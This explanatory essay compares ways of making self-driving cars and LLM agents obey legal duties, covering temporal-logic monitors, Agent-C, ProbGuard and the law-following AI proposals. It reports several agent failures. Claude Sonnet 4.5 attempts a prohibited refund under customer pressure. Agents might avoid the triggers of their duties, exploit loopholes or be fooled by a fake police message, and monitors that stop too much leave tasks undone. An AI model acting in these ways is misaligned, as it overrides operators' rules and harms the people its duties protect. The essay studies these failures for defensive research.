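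At the fire truck, one of the filter's two weaknesses would be that it can only choose among the actions the language model suggests, so it could not select "left lane" unless the model had listed it. When the human driver had moved to the left lane, the model ranked that action first in 1.8% of cases and among its top three in 33.9%.

The planning period is also short, at 2.5 seconds in the junction test. A car at 30 m/s covers 75 m in that time, but a four-second lane change takes 120 m. By the time the truck is close enough to make any plan fail the check, the car can only brake. It would then slow down and pass, using the exception for drivers who cannot change lanes, although it could have changed lanes a few seconds earlier.

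### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | If it misses the trigger | If the formula is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule loss (T4PC) | Access to the network, a differentiable system, many triggering examples | Nothing about a particular drive | The network drives as if there were no duty | The network learns the error, and removing it means retraining |
| Rule-based reward | A simulator in which the trigger occurs | Nothing about a particular drive | The network drives as if there were no duty | The policy may exploit the gap |
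| Plan repair (REDriver) | Access to plans and predictions | Each repair brings the plan closer to compliance | It makes no repair | It may turn a lawful plan into an unlawful one |
| Output correction (M4PC) | Sensor data, final commands and its own perception | Each command satisfies the rules found to be active | It makes no correction | It may turn a lawful command into an unlawful one |
| Filtering actions (SanDRA) | Predictions of other road users and a fail-safe plan | No collision, if others behave as assumed and the sensors miss nothing | Unlawful actions pass the check | It may reject lawful actions or admit unlawful ones |

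Developers can combine these methods. Training can teach the policy to change lanes early, which none of the correcting programs does well, and a correcting program can slow the car when the policy fails to respond. The combination helps most if the program detects the trigger independently of the policy. Suppose the policy recognizes 95% of stopped fire trucks and the correcting program 90%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.5% of the trucks. But if both use the same camera and flashing lights dazzle it, they will tend to miss the same trucks, and in the worst case the combination still misses 5%.

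## What traffic law teaches about specifying norms for other agents

Language models now run as software agents that send emails, issue refunds and change records through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. Their operators give them conditional duties too, such as notifying someone when something goes wrong, stopping when told to, or handing a case to a person. Engineers can treat the list of tool calls as the trace and check it with the same logic they use for a drive. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write such duties in LTLf, for example as G(*trigger* → F *response*). They use the formulas to block tool calls during a session and to grade recorded sessions.

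A duty to stop is the easiest to enforce, because a program only has to block every later tool call until the agent is released from the duty. A duty to notify is harder, because blocking tool calls cannot make an agent notify anyone. In Xiao and colleagues' system, such a duty counts as "active" until the required response occurs, and it fails only if the session ends without one. A duty to hand over also depends on the person who takes over. In Austin, the remote assistant gave the waiting car the wrong answer.

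### A duty to report a data breach

Suppose an agent handles a company's customer records. It must notify the security officer within 24 hours of finding a breach, unless an authority such as the police tells it to hold the notice back. This rule is invented, but it has the same four parts as a traffic duty:

| Part | In this rule | What the engineer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent finds a breach | When a suspicious login becomes a "breach" |
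| Required conduct | Notify the security officer within 24 hours | What the notice must contain, and whether sending it is enough |
| Exception | An authority has ordered a hold | Who counts as an authority, and how the agent can verify the order |
| Release | The officer has been notified | Whether a finding that proves mistaken also ends the duty |

With time in hours and *x* standing for any breach, a first formula is:

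G ∀*x* ( *found*(*x*) → F[0,24]( *notified*(*x*) ∨ *hold*(*x*) ) )

The symbol ∀*x* means "for every *x*". Without it, one notice could satisfy the duty for two different breaches, much as a monitor that does not track individual vehicles can mix up two cars. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a logic with both ∀ and clock times to monitor agents.

The formula has a loophole. If the police order a hold that lasts one hour, *hold*(*x*) has been true once within the limit, and the agent never has to notify anyone. A second formula revives the duty when the hold ends:

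G ∀*x* ( ( *hold_ends*(*x*) ∧ ¬O *notified*(*x*) ) → F[0,24]( *notified*(*x*) ∨ *hold*(*x*) ) )

This gives the agent a full 24 hours when the hold ends. If the hold lasts from hour 10 to hour 40, the new deadline is hour 64. If the hold had only paused the clock, the deadline would be hour 54. The rule does not specify whether a hold restarts the clock or pauses it. Both formulas also permit the agent to notify the officer during the hold. If the order forbids this, the engineer needs to add a separate prohibition. Similarly, a formula that lets a car cross a red line for an ambulance does not require it to cross.

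Counting steps works as a measure of time for a car, because its trace gains a new entry several times a second. Xiao and colleagues' operators count the agent's actions, so an agent that does nothing for two days adds nothing to its trace, and a limit of 24 steps would never run out. The monitor needs a clock that runs while the agent is idle. It also needs a record that outlasts the session. If the session ends ten minutes after the discovery, a check at that point reports a failure even though almost the whole day is left, and a new session with an empty history has no record of the duty.

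The duty to report a breach arises only when the agent finds one, so an agent that never opens the access log complies because the duty never arises. A penalty for late notices could train an agent not to look, which is another form of trigger avoidance. The company could extend the rule to breaches that the agent "should have found", but that phrase is open-textured. Testers can instead plant breaches and count how many the agent reports, as they would place a fire truck on a simulated road. In ordinary operation, a separate intrusion detector could trigger the duty whether or not the agent looks for breaches.

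"Notify" is hard to define because the duty concerns what a message means. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* sorts tools into classes by searching their names for keywords. If the keywords were "email" and "notify", this method would miss a proper report sent through the tool "post_message" but would count an email to the officer reading "minor irregularity, no action needed". Kekatos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that agents' obligations mix conditions on place, timing and the meaning of text, and that a single action rarely breaks them.

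The police exception is easier to fake for an agent than on the road. A driver can usually see whether an officer is directing traffic, but an agent receives text, and anyone can write "this is the police, do not report this". Requests to hold a report should therefore arrive through a channel the agent can authenticate, as California's geofencing messages come from designated officials. An agent could also create its own excuse for delay by asking the police at hour 23 whether it should wait.

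### One monitor for cars and household agents

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, working with researchers who had built LawBreaker and REDriver, applied one kind of monitor to both driving laws and a language-model agent. It estimates how likely a violation is before it happens:

1. **Define states.** A few true-or-false statements describe each moment, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination is a state.
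2. **Learn the probabilities.** The program records runs and counts how often each state follows another. In one example, the stove was off with the agent in the kitchen 184 times, and the next state had the stove on 31 times, a probability of about 17%.
3. **Add deadlines.** A countdown starts when the trigger occurs and ends in a violation unless the response comes in time.
4. **Predict.** At each step, the program calculates the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ.

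For the breach duty, suppose recorded runs show that an agent that has not yet sent its notice has a 10% chance of sending it in any given hour. With *r* hours left, the chance that it will miss the deadline is 0.9^*r*, which is 8% at the start and 31% with 11 hours left. If θ is 0.7, the monitor intervenes at that point, 13 hours after the discovery, while the agent can still comply. However, the published countdown allows one more step than the formula it encodes, so with hourly steps it would accept a notice in hour 25.

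In the driving tests, the monitor was run on Apollo, which contains no language model. The table shows how many seconds before the violation each warning came. REDriver's figures are for the strictest of the three settings tested.

| Scenario | *ProbGuard*, θ = 0.3 | *ProbGuard*, θ = 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
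| Red light, B | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Red light, C | 6.22 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Collision, A | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Collision, B | 12.57 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, is weak evidence that the monitor works, because at θ = 0.7 it also raised an alarm in every safe run. An alarm that was always on would have done as well. At θ = 0.3 the monitor raised no false alarms, but three of its seven warnings gave less than a second's notice. At that setting it warned earlier than REDriver in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. Wang and Wei report no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so the comparison does not show which is better.

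The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in a simulated home. The monitor could either stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt that named the rule and the risky step:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Strict stopping made the agent safe largely by preventing it from doing anything. Warnings worked better than stopping at θ = 0.5 on both measures. Warnings have no close equivalent in a driving system that only outputs steering and braking, because such a system cannot read them.

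Wang and Wei learned each model from only 30 runs. They calculated that a statistical guarantee would take at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for the household tasks. The household rules were safety rules rather than laws. The study therefore shows that the method transfers from cars to language-model agents, but not that such agents can meet a legal duty.

### Making the law the standard

A monitor enforces whatever rules someone gives it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that in high-stakes settings, above all in government, AI agents should follow a broad set of existing laws and refuse illegal orders. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever instructs them and break the law when doing so serves that person and the agents are likely to get away with it. Under the paper's proposal, the law would impose duties directly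 on AI agents without giving them rights.

Their argument for this starts with the weakness of penalties imposed after the fact. Legal immunity often protects officials and the state, so the threat of a lawsuit may not deter them from using a lawless agent. Human civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, and a government that replaced them with agents that obey unlawful orders would lose that check.

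O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that law is a more legitimate source of constraints than values chosen by an AI company, because elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about its meaning. In their view, language models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, so the older assumption that programmers would have to hard-code a few laws no longer holds.

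*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field. Besides obeying the law, AI systems could use legal methods of interpretation to resolve unclear instructions. Developers could also borrow legal structures, such as an employee's duty to act within the authority their employer gave them. Kolt and colleagues regard legal compliance as a minimum standard for good behaviour, since much harmful conduct is legal.

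A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, one of the posts in which O'Keefe first set out the idea, objected that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that simply pursue their objectives. This is persuasive for duties like breach notification, because the customers the duty protects are not the ones instructing the agent.

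**Law is incomplete.** Kolt and colleagues argue that all rules in natural language are incomplete, including the ones AI companies write, and that law at least has precedents and rules of interpretation for dealing with this. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested prompts based on such rules of interpretation and a procedure that rewrites ambiguous rules. Both showed initial promise in constraining how models interpret a rule. But models can agree on a wrong interpretation, and some of the Virginia formulas that converged were wrong.

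O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule. At the fire truck, a car would then drive at a speed it predicts a judge would call safe. They acknowledge that some legal questions will probably never reach a court, and that the prediction must exclude the agent's chances of bribing a judge or hiding evidence.

**Law differs by place.** A car can look up its position on a map and apply the local code. For a software agent, Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law could apply: where the agent operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, its user and the people it affects are. Several levels of law can also apply in one place. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes the federal, provincial, municipal and international rules that apply at once in Quebec. Kolt and colleagues suggest databases of local law that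 agents can query, but these help only after someone has decided which law governs, a question Kolt and colleagues leave open.

Laws can be unjust, and Kolt and colleagues say an AI system should not comply with those that support genocide or slavery. Harder cases include a lawful tax that harms a minority with little political power. They suggest international human rights as a possible standard, but warn that agents choosing which laws to obey could erode the rule of law. Traffic law offers little guidance here because its rules are seldom unjust in this way.

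**Agents may exploit the letter of the law.** An agent might follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose, for example by using page 40 of a routine report to notify the officer of a breach. Kolt and colleagues propose training agents in accepted legal reasoning and testing for loopholes that benchmarks miss. They add that lawyers exploit loopholes too. That comparison offers limited reassurance because many copies of one agent could exploit the same loophole at once, just as a software fault affects a whole fleet of cars.

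Strict obedience can also do harm. Legislatures write many laws expecting only partial enforcement, and Kolt and colleagues give the example of speeding in a medical emergency. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents may sometimes have to risk breaking a law. They also worry that one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent, and suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges decide such cases.

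*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt et al., 2026) predicts that, in the longer term, AI agents will also draft, interpret and enforce laws, including those that govern them. The law would then lose some of the independence that made it attractive as a standard. The paper suggests keeping consequential legal decisions with people. No driving system has a comparable influence over the traffic code.

### Formulas and natural-language principles

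An operator can give an agent its duties as formulas that a separate program checks, or as sentences that the agent's language model interprets. *Think Before You Act* (2026) argues for sentences because organizations already write their rules that way, so no translation is needed. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this approach "Pretty Please" enforcement. It recommends prompts for guidance and hard mechanisms wherever a policy is definite enough for them.

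Tests in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) support that advice. They simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The paper's program, Agent-C, checks each tool call against temporal rules while the model is generating it, and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. Agent-C raised conformance to the policies from 77.4% of cases to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks they completed properly also rose by about four percentage points. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may conform more often without the program.

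In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its prompt prohibited it, but Agent-C blocked the attempt.

The 100% measures agreement with the formulas, which can differ from the shop's policy. The shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published refund formula is too lenient as written, because it accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" and does not itself check that the card exists. The example formula for identifying customers is too strict, because it accepts only an email address, while the policy also allows a name and zip code.

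*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents break EU law when they carry out harmless-looking requests. It found that giving a model the relevant regulation also improved compliance, but did not make it complete. The benchmark does not cover interactions with several steps, so it could not test a duty to notify someone later.

The two approaches have different strengths:

| | Formula | Principle that a model interprets |
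|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Gives the same result whenever the propositions are the same, but misses anything outside its vocabulary | Can recognize a breach described in unfamiliar words, but may judge the same facts differently on another occasion |
| Exception | Applies only the exceptions someone has written, so nobody can argue it into another | Can recognize that a new exception is needed, but a user may talk it into a false one |
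| Vague term | Needs a number or another measurable substitute | Can weigh the context, but provides no fixed limit to check |

Combining rules with a language model can catch more dangerous actions but also raise more false alarms. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model reviewed every action that a set of rules had not blocked. The share of dangerous actions allowed fell from 6.4% to 0.3%, while false alarms rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. The model was often too cautious because it lacked facts about the project it was judging. As with a car's detector, whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a false alarm is.

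A model can also help write the rules without applying them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) used one to translate a medical agent's instructions, and the result covered much more of the original text than earlier hand-written rules had. In *VIGIL* (2026), a model drafts the policies but has no part in deciding whether a trace violates them. The translation still needs checking, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that nobody can directly verify that a formal policy matches an ambiguous text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares the translated policy's decisions with those of a language model that reads the original, which measures agreement with the model's reading rather than with the author's intention.

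For the breach duty, a sensible division would use the model for the two questions about meaning, whether an event is a breach and whether a draft notice describes it properly. The program would record the answers as propositions with times attached, then handle the deadline, the officer's address and the authentication of any hold without using the model. If the model's answer about a breach was uncertain, the agent could report a suspected breach, since a needless notice usually does little harm. If no notice had gone out by hour 23, the program could send a standard one, much as a correcting program brakes when the driving policy does not. No study has yet tested this arrangement on a legal duty to notify.

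### Where the analogy with driving fails

Traffic duties concern a fairly small set of things, but even *NeuroSTAR*'s 352 propositions were too few to express them all. An agent that handles records, contracts and messages may have to deal with almost any subject, and its tools change whenever someone installs a new one. A fixed vocabulary that nearly covers traffic duties will leave much larger gaps in office work.

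Driving also produces detailed records, such as the drone recordings used to set the Chinese lane-change thresholds. There is no comparable public record of how careful employees decide that a strange login is a breach. Companies could collect such decisions, but an expert would have to judge each case, whereas a drone measures vehicle positions automatically.

Test environments for agents are also less developed than driving simulators such as CARLA. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that existing agent benchmarks do not systematically test whether agents obey the law. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a benchmark that checks an agent's conduct throughout a task, because agents rewarded only for the result learn to neglect the rules along the way.

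Courts have had a century to decide what drivers must do, and most of those decisions concern visible conduct. But many laws relevant to office work depend on what a person knew or intended, and Kolt and colleagues note that knowledge and intent do not transfer easily to AI systems. It is unclear even whether an agent has "found" a breach if it processed the file containing the evidence but never mentioned that file.

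Software agents have two advantages over cars. Their tool calls are exact digital records, so a monitor can confirm that an email was sent without a camera. Many of their actions can also wait. An agent with a 24-hour deadline has time to ask a lawyer, while the car reaches the fire truck in ten seconds whether or not its software has determined what the law requires.
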